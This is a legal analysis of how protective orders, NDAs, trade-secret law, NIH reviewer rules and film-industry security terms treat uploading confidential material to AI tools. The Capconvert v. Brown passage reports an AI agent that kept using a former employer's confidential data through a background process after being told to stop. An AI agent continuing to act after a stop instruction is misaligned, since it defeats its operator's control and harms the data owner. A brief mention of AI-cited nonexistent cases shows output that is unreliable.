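Five days before *Morgan*, Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas went further in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc.* People living near a chemical plant in Kansas City had sued its past and present owners over air pollution. The protective order already restricted confidential information to "closed" AI tools, meaning secure tools that do not train on it for anyone else's benefit. Parties had to give notice before using a tool, so the others could object, and delete the information when the case ended. The companies asked Mitchell to keep all the material they produced in the case out of public AI tools, whether or not it was confidential, and she agreed.

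She accepted that once a tool had trained on a document, a party could not in practice retrieve it, even if the other side had handed it over by mistake. Two of the companies were subject to EU data protection law, and the employees and correspondents named in their files had not consented to such use. The companies were also in an industry that the US government classes as critical infrastructure.

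Mitchell also expected that limiting everyone to closed tools would encourage "more fulsome document productions". In a large case, a party often has to hand over whole documents that are mostly irrelevant, because it normally cannot black out the irrelevant parts. If opponents could put these documents into a public AI tool, she reasoned, companies might hold back borderline documents or ask for extensive redactions.

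This is a plausible guess about incentives, but the order still lets the residents post the non-confidential documents on a website or give them to journalists, so a company that fears exposure still has a reason to hold back. One of their lawyers could publish a memo but could not ask a free chatbot to summarize it. Mitchell answered that public AI tools collect information in one place on a new scale and make it impossible to retrieve. But a document posted on the internet is also hard to retrieve, and a chatbot does not publish what its users upload. Her argument is stronger if it is about volume, because lawyers have little reason to post 100,000 documents online but a good reason to upload them all for analysis.

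Her ruling may have limited influence on other courts. Favro expects judges to decide case by case, and Bush warns that a party seeking the same restriction in a routine contract dispute could look obstructive.

### An agent with access to a folder

These clauses mostly refer to uploading, inputting or submitting documents, which fits a person pasting text into a chatbot better than an AI agent that opens files itself. On December 2, 2026, another Kansas magistrate judge, Jennifer Wieland, had to apply such a clause to an agent in *Airbnb v. Tillman*. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark case, gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, access to a folder containing Airbnb's confidential files. The order required him to certify the tool's safeguards in writing first, and he had not. He conceded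 that Codex had reviewed an expert report, but argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files never left his drive.

Wieland ruled that giving the agent access counted as submission and that Tillman had violated the order. This reading is sensible if the agent sends the text it reads to a model on the company's servers, as such products usually do. The *OnePlus* order would have been clearer here, because it also forbids letting a public platform reach confidential material through plug-ins, cloud syncing or automated workflows.

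Courts have not settled the penalty for breaking these clauses. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) notes that neither *Morgan* nor *Jeffries* fully addressed the question, and that the usual remedy of retrieving the document may not work once a provider has trained on it.

### Cost and unequal access

Dominguez Braswell conceded that her clause would, for now, rule out most or all cheap mainstream AI tools for confidential documents. She also conceded that this disadvantages people without lawyers, who might be unable to afford an enterprise account, or to buy one at all without an organization behind them. She decided that the risk to the documents mattered more, but tried to limit the harm by warning both sides against marking too much as confidential and pointing out that Morgan could still use AI for work that involved no confidential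 information. In a footnote she asked how people without lawyers would keep up with large firms that spend heavily on AI, but did not answer.

Mitchell was less sympathetic. The residents argued that losing public tools would raise their costs, but gave no figures. She replied that they and their lawyers had started a class action knowing it would be expensive, and that the limit applied equally to both sides. The same limit is a heavier burden on one side when the other already has enterprise contracts, but her answer is reasonable for plaintiffs whose lawyers can buy a closed tool. The Kansas rule would be much harsher on someone like Morgan, who could not put even unmarked documents into an ordinary chatbot, so the warning against over-marking would not help him.

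The gap may be smaller than Dominguez Braswell feared, since an ordinary business subscription would qualify if its standard terms contained the promises her clause requires. The blanket bans make no exception for such subscriptions. Bush calls the *Fiorito* ban particularly burdensome for Michael Fiorito, who had no lawyer, yet recommends a blanket ban in cases like his because it is almost impossible to break by accident. Fredrikson, a law firm, objects that a blanket ban also stops parties from using AI on the most expensive work in large cases.

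### Fry v. Fry and sealed records

A protective order does not by itself keep a document out of the court's public file. The public has a right of access to court records, so a party who wants to keep a filing secret must ask the judge to seal it. Under the California model order, marking a document confidential does not entitle anyone to have it sealed.

In *Fry v. Fry*, decided in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania on August 27, 2026, a man representing himself asked the court to seal unredacted documents. An earlier order had required him to disclose his use of AI, and he reported uploading redacted copies to non-enterprise versions of Claude. According to Reed Smith's *Uploading Litigation Documents to Public AI Tools May Defeat Sealing*, the court relied on Anthropic's privacy and training pages to find that the uploads were not private. It refused to seal the documents wholesale because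 it considered sealing inappropriate for a document he had already given to "a private, for-profit research and artificial intelligence company". It also ordered him to list under oath the tool he used, every prompt and every document he uploaded.

The order to disclose every prompt goes much further than the one in *Morgan*, where the judge required disclosure of only the tool's name and recognized that prompts could be work product. Reed Smith notes that the Pennsylvania court did not rule on work product, so the decision is weak authority for demanding prompts in other cases.

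The refusal to seal was narrower than it first appears. *Out of the Frying Pan and Into the Fire* (Jablon, 2026) explains that the court did seal some of the redacted information that Anthropic had never received. The court was applying strict scrutiny, a demanding First Amendment test that favors public access. The man had also presumably redacted what he thought most sensitive before uploading, which was a good reason not to seal the rest, regardless of who had received it.

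The court's stated reason does not fit how judges treat email and cloud storage. The email objection that critics raised against *Heppner* is stronger here, because Google and Microsoft are also private, for-profit companies. Dominguez Braswell had rejected a similar inference about Gmail, although she was discussing privacy and work product rather than sealing. A seal is meant to keep a document from the public, and one company's possession of a copy does not make it public. Anthropic's terms could still matter if they made wider exposure likely. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* expects judges in general to look at how outside systems can access and use data.

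Jablon assumes that the court would have refused any seal if the man had uploaded unredacted copies. If so, the refusal would depend entirely on Anthropic's possession of the documents, and the comparison with email would be a serious objection.

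## Non-disclosure agreements and trade secrets

Companies share far more confidential documents in ordinary business than in lawsuits, usually under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). This contract limits how the recipient may use the information and with whom they may share it. A judge can add an AI clause to a protective order partway through a case, but neither party to an NDA can change it alone. If a recipient uploads a document to an AI system in 2026 under an NDA signed in 2019, the 2019 wording therefore applies unless both parties have agreed to change it.

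### One spreadsheet and five clauses

Suppose a manufacturer is thinking of buying one of its suppliers. The supplier sends a spreadsheet of its customers, prices and profit margins under a 2019 NDA that does not mention AI. An analyst at the manufacturer has to brief her managers that afternoon, so she uploads the spreadsheet to an AI system and asks for a summary. The system might be a consumer chatbot that trains on inputs, an enterprise tool whose provider promises not to train and deletes data after 30 days, or a model that the manufacturer runs on its own servers. Five clauses of the NDA matter:

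- The manufacturer may use the information only to evaluate the purchase.
- It may disclose the information only to employees and "representatives", such as its lawyers and accountants, who need to know it and have a duty to keep it confidential.
- It must protect the information as carefully as its own, and with at least reasonable care.
- Its staff may use whatever general knowledge stays in their unaided memory, which lawyers call a residuals clause.
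- On request, it must return or destroy the information and certify in writing that it has done so.

The table gives the likely result under each clause, assuming that the manufacturer does not train its own model on the spreadsheet.

| Clause | Consumer chatbot | Enterprise tool | In-house model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Clear breach | No breach | No breach |
| Permitted recipients | Clear breach | Arguable | No breach |
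| Standard of care | Probable breach | No breach if the company vetted the provider | No breach if the servers are secure |
| Residual knowledge | No excuse | No excuse | No excuse needed |
| Return or destruction | Clear breach | Arguable | No breach if the company deletes its copies |

The analyst's own use of the spreadsheet is within the NDA's permitted purpose whichever system she uses, because she is evaluating the purchase. Using the consumer chatbot breaches the NDA because the chatbot's terms let the provider use the spreadsheet to improve its product. Training an in-house model on the spreadsheet would raise the same problem, since the manufacturer's purchasing department might later use the model to bargain with the supplier's competitors.

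**Recipients.** Eric Ostroff, a trade-secrets lawyer, points out in Bloomberg Law's *Non-Disclosure Agreement Drafting Must Account for AI’s Risks* (2026) that the provider of a consumer chatbot is neither an employee nor an authorized representative. The enterprise provider is harder to classify. Stephenson Harwood's *Confidential information, NDAs and AI* warns that a secure platform is not necessarily a permitted one, and that the upload may itself be a disclosure even if nobody compromises the data. That is a fair reading of an NDA that allows disclosure only to listed recipients. Applied consistently, though, it would put the manufacturer in breach for emailing the spreadsheet through a hosted mail service, which businesses did routinely in 2019.

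A court that considered trade custom would probably avoid that result. The manufacturer therefore has the better argument if its provider must keep the data confidential and may only process it. The argument is much weaker if the NDA requires every recipient to sign its terms, as the FDIC's vendor form does, because an AI provider is unlikely to sign.

The in-house model sends nothing to an outsider, but the manufacturer could still break the need-to-know condition if its system stored the summary where anyone in the company could search for it.

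The care clause mainly concerns leaks and theft, so reasonable care does not excuse a deliberate disclosure to someone not on the list of permitted recipients. In the same clause, the manufacturer promises to treat the supplier's information like its own. If the manufacturer's staff already paste its secrets into free chatbots, they could paste in the supplier's without breaking that promise, and only the clause's minimum of reasonable care would protect the supplier.

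**Residual knowledge.** Parties agree to residuals clauses because people cannot unlearn what they have read. The usual clause covers what the recipient's staff remember "unaided", which hardly describes someone consulting software. The manufacturer might still argue that a model, like an analyst, keeps only a general impression of a document. However, a lawyer writes on Mondaq that people forget over time, whereas a model can retain confidential information indefinitely. The clause also does not allow anyone to hand over the spreadsheet in the first place.

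### Why deletion is hard after training

The duty to return or destroy information is hard to meet even if the provider never trains on the information. The analyst can delete her chat history, but as Ostroff explains, she cannot reach the provider's server logs, cached prompts, backups or subcontractors' systems. A fixed deletion period in an enterprise contract helps because the manufacturer can wait 30 days and then sign the certificate with some confidence. The manufacturer should keep a record of which product the analyst used and on what terms. Some NDAs also excuse routine backup copies that stay confidential, which would help the enterprise user much more than the consumer.

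Confidential information is harder to remove once a model has been trained on it. During training, software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in response to each passage of text. The spreadsheet's effect on the weights mixes with that of everything else, so there is no file inside the model for an engineer to find and erase. The developer could retrain the model without the spreadsheet, but is unlikely to pay for that to satisfy one NDA. Researchers have proposed cheaper "unlearning" methods, but it is difficult to verify that they remove all of the information.

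National Law Review's *Loose Lips, Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a developer cannot "untrain" a model, which is right for most practical purposes. The supplier's margins still may not reappear in another user's chat, because models are more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data, and a single spreadsheet may leave nothing recoverable. But the manufacturer cannot check this, and it has to certify that the information is gone, not just unlikely to resurface.

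If the analyst had turned training off, the manufacturer would have a reasonable defense under the purpose clause, but she would still have given the spreadsheet to an outsider. Ostroff notes that many employees have not turned training off.

### What courts have decided

No court appears to have held that an AI upload breached an ordinary NDA between two businesses. The results in the table therefore rest on general contract rules and lawyers' hedged opinions. Ostroff writes that employees "may be violating" NDAs, and National Law Review says that an upload "may constitute a breach". Lawyers also earn fees from redrafting contracts, so they have some reason to stress the danger.

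Lawsuits are probably rare because the supplier seldom learns of an upload and would struggle to show what it lost. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses the related difficulty of proving that a developer's model used a particular secret. The supplier could prove a breach without this evidence, but might need it to recover much money.

The closest decision, from New Zealand, concerns an employment agreement. In *QTR v BXD* (2025), an employee facing disciplinary action had used an AI program to prepare responses, and the employer asked the Employment Relations Authority, which decides workplace disputes, to prevent further uploads. According to Duncan Cotterill's *AI use in Disciplinary Processes*, the Authority found it more likely than not that the employee had uploaded internal documents, colleagues' personal details and technical information.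 It held that this disclosed confidential information, breaching both the employment agreement and the employer's AI policy, and ordered the employee not to do it again. Prisk (2026) adds in *Employee Breaches Confidentiality by Using GenAI* that one of the employee's documents cited legal cases that did not exist.

The Authority treated the upload as a disclosure without requiring evidence that anyone had read the material, which would help the supplier. But the employer also had an AI policy, so the decision offers weaker support where the only relevant document is an old contract that does not mention AI.

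A Moscow court reached a similar result in a case published in July 2026. Energoprof, a group of companies, had dismissed its sales director, Yekaterina Remizova, after she put internal sales and financial data into the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. *Uploading a Report to an AI Chatbot*, by the law firm Revera, presents the upload as a disclosure of trade secrets that justified dismissal on its own. But Meduza's *Moscow company fires top manager for uploading trade secrets to DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the company also accused Remizova of forwarding documents to her personal email and telling a supplier about its plans for a new generator brand. The court overturned one of the disciplinary orders and awarded her 10,000 rubles, but not the five-million-ruble severance payment she wanted. Because of the other accusations, the case is weak evidence of how a court would treat an upload alone,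 and it was decided under Russian employment and trade-secret law.

AI agents complicate the duty to stop using confidential information. In *Capconvert v. Brown*, a search-marketing agency accused a former employee, Benjamin Brown, of using its confidential data to build a competitor. A federal court in Northern California issued a temporary order barring him from using the data or any bots developed with it, then a preliminary injunction in May 2026, according to *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* (2026). Brown said he had told his AI agent to "Stop working" and to disable its scheduled jobs, but a background process had kept using the data.

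Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge found in July that Brown had violated the temporary order. The judge rejected the distinction between Brown's acts and his agent's, writing that it "rings hollow".

The order expressly covered bots, so the decision carries less weight for an NDA that does not. But a manufacturer that promised to stop using the spreadsheet would have a similar problem if one of its agents could still open the folder.

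### Trinidad v. OpenAI and "reasonable measures"

An NDA binds only the parties to it, but trade-secret law also lets an owner sue a thief who never signed anything. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others do not know it.

Judge Jon Tigar of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied this test to ChatGPT in his January 5, 2026 *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*. Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, claimed that she had invented several improvements to AI systems while using ChatGPT, including memory that persists across conversations, and that OpenAI had taken and sold them.

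Judge Tigar dismissed the trade-secret claim because Trinidad had not alleged any measures to keep her "protocols and frameworks" secret. She said she had developed them in ChatGPT, which meant giving them to OpenAI. He relied on the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, under which an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information".

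Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of ChatGPT's output. Tigar answered that a person can own information that is not secret. Trinidad also argued that the terms were an unfair contract imposed on her, so her consent to them did not count. Tigar held that this made no difference, because the test concerns what she did to protect the information, and she had accepted the terms and disclosed it.

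He dismissed the case without leave to amend, calling her theory "highly improbable" and noting that courts had repeatedly dismissed similar suits of hers as frivolous. Nobody had a reason to examine details such as what OpenAI's terms promised about confidentiality or whether Trinidad had turned training off. The order is therefore good authority that an owner who takes no precautions has no trade secret, but it settles little about owners who take some. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* goes further, concluding from the order and *Heppner* that sharing secrets with a public AI platform without safeguards is "legally equivalent to disclosing it to the world". That conclusion is too broad for the supplier in the spreadsheet example.

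Trinidad disclosed her own information, whereas the supplier shared its spreadsheet under an NDA, a standard protective measure. The analyst's breach does not show that the supplier was careless, so the supplier can still claim a trade secret as long as the information has not become generally known. If the chatbot started repeating the figures to competitors, the supplier could lose the secret and would have to seek compensation from the manufacturer.

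Employees' uploads fall between these two situations. In 2023 Samsung engineers pasted the company's source code into ChatGPT to debug it, and Samsung responded by banning such tools. Samsung had not chosen to disclose its code, but IPWatchdog warns that employees who accept consumer terms for work may unknowingly commit their employer to letting the provider train on its data. An employer that knows employees are doing this and does nothing will find it hard to show that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

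### Is an enterprise provider like a cloud host?

Under *Ruckelshaus*, disclosing a trade secret removes its protection only when the recipient has no duty of confidentiality, which also supports the use of enterprise tools. IPWatchdog argues that a commercial license forbidding the provider to train on data or disclose it works much like an NDA with a consultant, which courts have long accepted as a reasonable measure to protect secrecy. Companies likewise keep trade secrets on rented servers without losing legal protection.

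The argument is persuasive, although no court has confirmed it for AI. IPWatchdog expects judges to look beyond the license to who could use the tool, what the company let those users enter and whether it trained them. It also notes that Anthropic keeps some information for abuse monitoring even under its strictest retention terms, a fact an opponent could raise. Running a model in-house avoids that objection, but many companies cannot afford to.

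The comparison between an AI provider and a cloud host is stronger in trade-secret law than under an NDA. The owner of a trade secret is choosing a vendor for its own information, while the recipient under an NDA is choosing one for somebody else's and may have promised to show it only to people on a fixed list. The manufacturer could therefore upload its own price list to an enterprise AI tool with little risk to its trade secrets, but face a plausible claim for breach of contract if it uploaded the supplier's spreadsheet to the same tool.

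The standard for reasonable secrecy measures will probably become more demanding. IPWatchdog compares the situation to the arrival of the internet, when companies that were slow to adopt passwords and firewalls risked losing trade secret protection. The law also does not protect information that others can readily work out by proper means, and Gershenson and Pope (2026) suggest in *Trade Secrets 2026* that AI systems may make it easier to reconstruct a secret from public sources. They foresee a possible arms race in which companies spend too much on protective measures.

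### The NIH and its peer reviewers

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, requires the outside scientists who assess its grant applications to sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement barred them from disclosing or transmitting an application to "another individual", or discussing it with one, without permission. In *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (June 2023), NIH applied this duty to AI, announcing that uploading any part of an application or critique to an online generative AI tool violates the confidentiality rules.

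The wording of the old NIH reviewer agreement alone gives limited support for reading it as a ban on uploads to AI tools, because an AI system is not an individual. NIH relied on the agreement's purpose, reasoning that a useful critique requires detailed input and that AI tools do not guarantee where data goes or who may see it later. NIH also rewrote the agreement to mention AI and required every reviewer to sign the new version. It called the change a clarification, which implied that the old agreement had already prohibited such uploads.

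NIH's ban was broader than its confidentiality rationale. It covered any use of generative AI to analyze applications or write critiques, not only online tools, although NIH could make exceptions for accessibility. STM Publishing News' *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review* reports that several scientists objected on NIH's blog that some models work offline and so don't breach confidentiality. The psychiatric geneticist Jake Michaelson called the ban a "technophobic retreat". The National Science Foundation (NSF), another US funding agency, has a narrower rule. Its *Notice to Research Community* bars reviewers from uploading proposals to "non-approved" generative AI tools.

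NIH (2026) reminded researchers in May that it still prohibits reviewers from using generative AI for their critiques. Its 2023 reasoning about confidentiality no longer fits every tool, since an enterprise contract can specify where data goes and who may see it. But the reminder covered research integrity in general, including invented references and applications written largely by AI, so NIH may now have other reasons for the ban.

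### New clauses and old agreements

Lawyers now recommend several kinds of AI clause for NDAs. The strictest, which National Law Review calls the most protective approach, bans putting confidential information into any AI tool. It causes the same problem with ordinary office software that a client's "no AI" rule causes for a law firm. A training ban is narrower and only stops the provider from training AI on the information. This addresses the harm that is hardest to undo, but the provider can still keep a copy. A permitted-tool clause allows enterprise products that meet conditions such as no training and limited retention.

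Other clauses deal with the consequences of an upload. Stephenson Harwood suggests that the recipient should be fully liable if its use of AI goes wrong, and should treat any summary containing confidential information as confidential. Ostroff would let the disclosing party ask which tools the recipient used. He would also require the recipient to make reasonable efforts to have information destroyed on the AI provider's systems, and let it state in its certificate of destruction what it cannot reach. National Law Review reports that AI clauses are becoming standard in sophisticated deals, but gives no figures.

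New AI wording in a company's template can weaken its position under older agreements, as with Random House's electronic-rights clauses. The riskiest change is to redefine "disclosure" to include submitting information to an AI system, because this suggests that the word did not already cover it. The supplier could reply that careful lawyers often add words to remove doubt, and that its 2026 template is poor evidence of what it and the manufacturer meant in 2019. This reply is convincing for the consumer chatbot, whose provider is a third party in the ordinary sense, but less convincing for the enterprise tool, where the old wording is unclear.

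A permitted-tool clause can also hurt the company that wrote it. If the supplier's new template allows enterprise AI tools, the supplier will find it harder to argue that the manufacturer harmed it by using one under the old template. It could still argue that the manufacturer needed permission, which the old template did not give.

NIH avoided much of this problem by describing its new wording as a clarification and having reviewers sign again. Companies can similarly add an addendum to their existing NDAs, which the article on Mondaq recommends as a way to avoid renegotiating whole agreements. The addendum should state that it confirms what the old clause already required. If the other side refuses to sign, the company will at least learn before any dispute that the two sides may read the old clause differently.

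## Content-security terms in film and television production

An unreleased film passes through many companies besides the studio. Translators need the script to write subtitles, and effects houses need the footage. A leak from any of them can give away the ending or put a pirated copy online before the premiere. Studios therefore impose content-security terms, the contract clauses and audit standards that control how suppliers handle unreleased work. An NDA mostly limits who may see information, whereas these terms also cover the supplier's computers, networks and staff.

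### From the studio to the supplier

A supplier's contract with its client makes content-security terms binding, but much of the detail comes from the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body of the major US studios. According to HPA's *Trusted Partner Network Updates Motion Picture Association Content Security Best Practices*, the MPA has managed security assessments of suppliers for more than three decades. It publishes its standards as the Content Security Best Practices and owns the Trusted Partner Network (TPN), which accredits auditors to check suppliers against them. OTTVerse's *TPN Updates MPA Best Practices to Include Hardening Guidelines* describes the scheme as voluntary, though a studio is free to send its work only to suppliers who take part.

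TPN awards suppliers shields that studios can look up. Under its earlier system, a supplier could earn a Blue Shield by publishing its own answers to a questionnaire, according to APEX's *TPN Enhances Shield Tier System to Strengthen Content Security*. For the higher Gold Shield, a supplier must fix every shortfall against the best practices and have TPN review the fixes, according to Winslow's *TPN to Launch Enhanced Shield Tier System to Strengthen Global Content Security*. For a Gold Star Shield, it must also meet a set of additional recommendations.

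Suppliers have to pass the terms on to their own service providers. Those contracts should include confidentiality agreements and background checks for the provider's staff, destruction of data when the service ends, and notice to the client if anyone subcontracts the work. A client can also require a remote worker's roommate or spouse to sign a confidentiality agreement.

### Old security duties and a new tool

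These details come from version 5.3.1 of the best practices, dated August 2025. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) MPA Content Security Best Practices v5.3.1* (2026), a cross-reference between security standards, reproduces much of the text. Most of the text covers ordinary matters such as networks, file transfers and passwords, and does not mention AI.

A translator might paste a script into a consumer chatbot to get a first draft of the subtitles. The best practices forbid sharing information about unreleased work on any "social media platform, forum, blog post, or website" without the client's express written consent. A chatbot usually runs on a website, so the literal words cover it. But the other items on the list are places where people publish things, and a chatbot does not publish what its users enter. The translator can reasonably argue that the clause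 is about public disclosure, although that argument is weaker if the provider trains on the script and the chatbot might repeat lines from it.

The rule on service providers fits AI better, because an AI company is an outside company providing a service. A consumer subscription will not include background checks on the provider's staff or a promise to tell the studio about subcontractors. The rule defines service providers as companies "that are paid for services provided", so the provider of a free chatbot falls outside the literal definition, even though free chatbots often have the worst terms. An auditor would be unlikely to accept that gap as an excuse.

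Suppliers must block access to unauthorized internet sites and services from any system that stores or processes content, including an editor's workstation. They must also disable or limit the clipboard in remote sessions, so that someone working from home cannot easily copy dialogue into a browser. These rules are simpler to apply because they do not depend on whether an AI provider is a third party or whether typing into a chatbot counts as disclosure. The internet rule would also stop an AI agent on the workstation from contacting its provider. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, by contrast, the judge had to decide whether giving an agent access to a folder was a "submission". The internet rule is weaker where the supplier decides which sites to authorize, as it normally does, because it may authorize one that handles content carelessly.

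An effects house might upload a shot to an online AI tool to remove visible wires. Under the best practices, content should travel only through dedicated transfer systems, with prior approval, and the supplier should delete it from those systems after 24 hours. A browser upload bypasses these controls. Even if the house argued that the AI service was its transfer system, a provider that kept the footage for 30 days would break the deletion rule.

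The effects house could comply with all of these duties if it ran the same kind of model on its own isolated network. The old rules restrict how material can leave the building, so they exclude most unapproved online AI tools but not local ones.

### What the MPA added about AI

Version 5.3 added controls specifically for AI. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, links them to studios' fears that a supplier might inadvertently let a model train on their content. AWS has a commercial interest because it wrote this to show how its products meet the standard, but its explanation fits the standard's text.

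Suppliers must now have a formal AI security policy, cover AI in their acceptable use rules and "obtain client approval for AI/ML application use". According to AWS, they must also scan models and datasets for malicious content and set up AI applications with access controls and logging.

The approval requirement is broader than the old duties because it covers AI that a supplier has developed in-house as well as AI it licenses. An effects house that runs a model on an isolated network now has to ask for approval, even though nothing leaves its premises. Preventing leaks is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the requirement, and clients also want to know whether AI made part of what they are buying.

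A separate list of guidance beside the main requirement includes a stricter instruction, "Only use internally managed and sandboxed LLMs". LLMs are the language models behind chatbots, and sandboxing cuts them off from other systems. If this list is what TPN means by additional recommendations, a supplier can use a client-approved outside enterprise tool and still hold a Gold Shield, but needs an internally managed, sandboxed model for Gold Star.

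A written policy guarantees little about daily practice. *Content security inseparable from overall cybersecurity* (Roseveare, 2026) covers TPN's first report on its assessment data, which found that most suppliers had basic policies but applied technical controls inconsistently, in ways that closely matched real attacks. TPN's president, Terri Davies, told IBC that organizations "routinely overestimate" how well their controls work. The report was about cybersecurity in general, but the problem is probably worse for chatbots, because an auditor who reads an AI policy has little chance of finding out what a translator pasted into a chatbot on a phone.

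### Netflix's guidance

Netflix published guidance in 2025 for filmmakers, production partners and suppliers who want to use generative AI. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes it at length. Partners must tell their Netflix contact about any intended use, and check it against five principles:

- The output does not copy identifiable features of material the partner does not own, or infringe copyright.
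- The tool does not "store, reuse, or train on" production data, whether inputs or outputs.
- Where possible, the tool runs in an enterprise-secured environment.
- The generated material is temporary and will not be in the finished work.
- Nobody uses AI to replace or create performances or union-covered work without consent.

If the partner can confidently answer yes to all five, telling Netflix may be enough. If any answer is "no" or "unsure", the partner needs to ask Netflix for guidance, and Netflix may then require written approval. Netflix always requires written approval for some uses, including those involving an actor's likeness, personal data or other people's intellectual property. The software developer Willison (2025) quoted the same principles that November.

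Under a separate rule, partners may not put Netflix's scripts, unreleased assets or production images into AI tools "unless explicitly approved". The rule has no exception for secure tools, so a partner whose enterprise contract forbids all storage and training satisfies the second principle but still needs approval before uploading a script.

The second principle is also strict. Netflix lists storing, reusing and training separately, which avoids the ambiguity of the clause in *Morgan v. V2X*. A tool that keeps prompts for 30 days to detect abuse therefore fails the test. In a protective order, such wording might exclude nearly every commercial product. It does less damage under Netflix's system because the partner answers "no" and sends an email, and someone can quickly grant an exception.

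The table applies the guidance to some common uses.

| Use on a Netflix production | What the partner needs |
|---|---|
| Moodboard images made from a general description | Notice to Netflix |
| The same images made by uploading the script | Explicit approval |
| A tool that stores or trains on production data | Guidance from Netflix, and possibly written approval |
| An AI-generated shot in the finished episode | Written approval |
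| A main character or central setting | Written approval |
| A digital replica of an actor | The actor's documented consent, compliance with guild rules and written approval |

Netflix gives a second killer doll for *Squid Game* as an example of a key creative element. According to Cineuropa, it also provides a matrix that sorts common uses by risk. TVBEurope reports that Netflix's principles also apply to suppliers who combine several AI tools into a custom workflow, so a supplier must vet every tool in the workflow.

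Mark Lezama, a copyright litigator at Knobbe Martens, thought the guidance could reduce Netflix's legal and reputational risk but saw difficulties in implementing it. He noted that it depends on partners complying. By July 2026, even with the guidance in place, Netflix's creative partners had used generative AI workflows in 300 of its titles that year, according to Fortune (2026).

### Advertising and Canadian production

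Makers of commercials also handle unreleased work, such as storyboards for an unannounced product. In a 2025 checklist, AICP, the US trade association for commercial production companies, told its post-production members to use a "closed loop" AI system that does not train on confidential information. In the next sentence, it told them to use a locally hosted tool that sends nothing to external servers. These are different standards, and most enterprise tools meet only the first.

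In August 2026 Denise Gilmartin, AICP's vice president for business affairs, gave advice that is easier to follow. It allows members to use outside providers, but they should not upload scripts, storyboards or earlier campaigns without the client's written approval, and they should confirm that the platform's agreement protects the material and forbids training on it. She also warned members to read the agreement itself, not just the provider's FAQ.

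Canadian producers had received similar advice in October 2024, when the law firm Dentons wrote *Generative AI in Media Production* for the Canadian Media Producers Association. Dentons warns that some AI services claim an unrestricted right to use whatever people enter, so a secret character design could turn up in another user's results. It suggests checking whether users can switch training off and whether the production's lawyer has approved the tool. It compares reviewing an AI provider's terms to reviewing those of stock-footage libraries, some of which offer film producers a special rider to their standard contract. A producer could ask an AI company for a similar rider.

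Netflix, AICP and the MPA all tell suppliers to get the client's agreement before putting its material into an AI tool. Dentons puts more weight on the producer's own checks, partly because its readers are often the clients. Its guide also came out at least several months before the others, when fewer clients had an AI policy.

### Security and ownership

Content security concerns who can see or keep unreleased material. Whether anyone holds copyright in AI output, and whether that output infringes someone else's work, are separate questions. For example, an effects house that generates a creature with AI on an isolated computer leaks nothing, but may deliver something its client cannot own.

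Old contracts can cause problems even if they don't mention AI. Dentons notes that a distribution agreement may require all deliverables to be "original" and capable of copyright protection, which in its view AI-generated content is not. AICP cites a standard music agreement for advertisements, in which the music company promises that everything is wholly original and its own creation. If the client and the composer agree to use AI, that promise is false when they sign it. Gilmartin advises members to exclude AI-generated material from their promises about ownership, since US copyright protects only the human contribution.

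Studios and suppliers have largely settled the security question through guidance, without waiting for courts, mainly because the client can decide it. A studio can permit a translator to use a particular tool, but its permission cannot create a copyright in a machine-made image or stop a stranger from suing because the image resembles her painting. Those disputes involve outsiders who never signed the contract. For example, the MPA sent a cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in February 2026, and Knapp (2026), in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, reports that the two sides agreed on protections that August. A studio with a careless supplier has easier remedies, such as sending the next job elsewhere.

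Studios also have good reason to set rules in advance, because a script's secrecy is worth most before release and a judgment two years later does them little good. But the lack of lawsuits does not prove that suppliers obey the rules. A client seldom learns about an upload that causes no visible leak, as is also true with NDAs.

### Approval, built-in AI and liability

The MPA's text requires client approval for AI "application use" but does not specify whether the client approves a tool once, for each project or for each task. An effects house may also have two clients in practice, the production company that hired it and the studio that owns the film, and approval from the first may not bind the second. Netflix's general security guidance tells crews to send questions to its Studio & Corporate Security team, while its AI guidance refers them to their "Netflix contact". A cautious supplier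 would ask that contact for a written reply naming the tool, the material and the project.

AI features in ordinary software are as hard to manage in film and television production as in a law firm. The MPA's rule covers any licensed AI application, which on a literal reading includes an editing program's noise reduction. Dentons leaves such embedded functions out of its guide and suggests that people asked to sign an AI ban negotiate exceptions for unobjectionable uses, such as correcting color or pitch. These exceptions are sensible for ownership, since adjusting the color of a shot does not change who made it. They are less reliable for security, because a color tool that sends each frame to a server exposes the whole film, unlike one that runs on the editor's machine. An exception meant to cover both ownership and security should therefore depend on where the software processes the material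 as well as on what it does.

In its checklist, AICP raises the same concern about meeting and review platforms, including Zoom and Evercast, which may keep what passes through their AI features. It tells members to have their IT staff check every setting. This works only for accounts the member controls, since an agency that hosts the review session may have chosen different settings.

Companies also disagree about who pays when something goes wrong. Dentons suggests that producers ban unapproved AI in their contracts with employees and contractors and add an indemnity, a promise to cover losses from breaking the ban. AICP's 2025 model wording instead puts the risk on the agency, which covers any infringement claim, while the post-production house gives no warranty about AI-generated material. Read literally, that wording would make the agency pay even if the house had told the tool to copy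 a famous artist. Gilmartin's later formula is fairer: "you indemnify me for your stuff, and I'll indemnify you for mine." Under it, the house is responsible for its own prompts and the agency for the materials and instructions it supplies.

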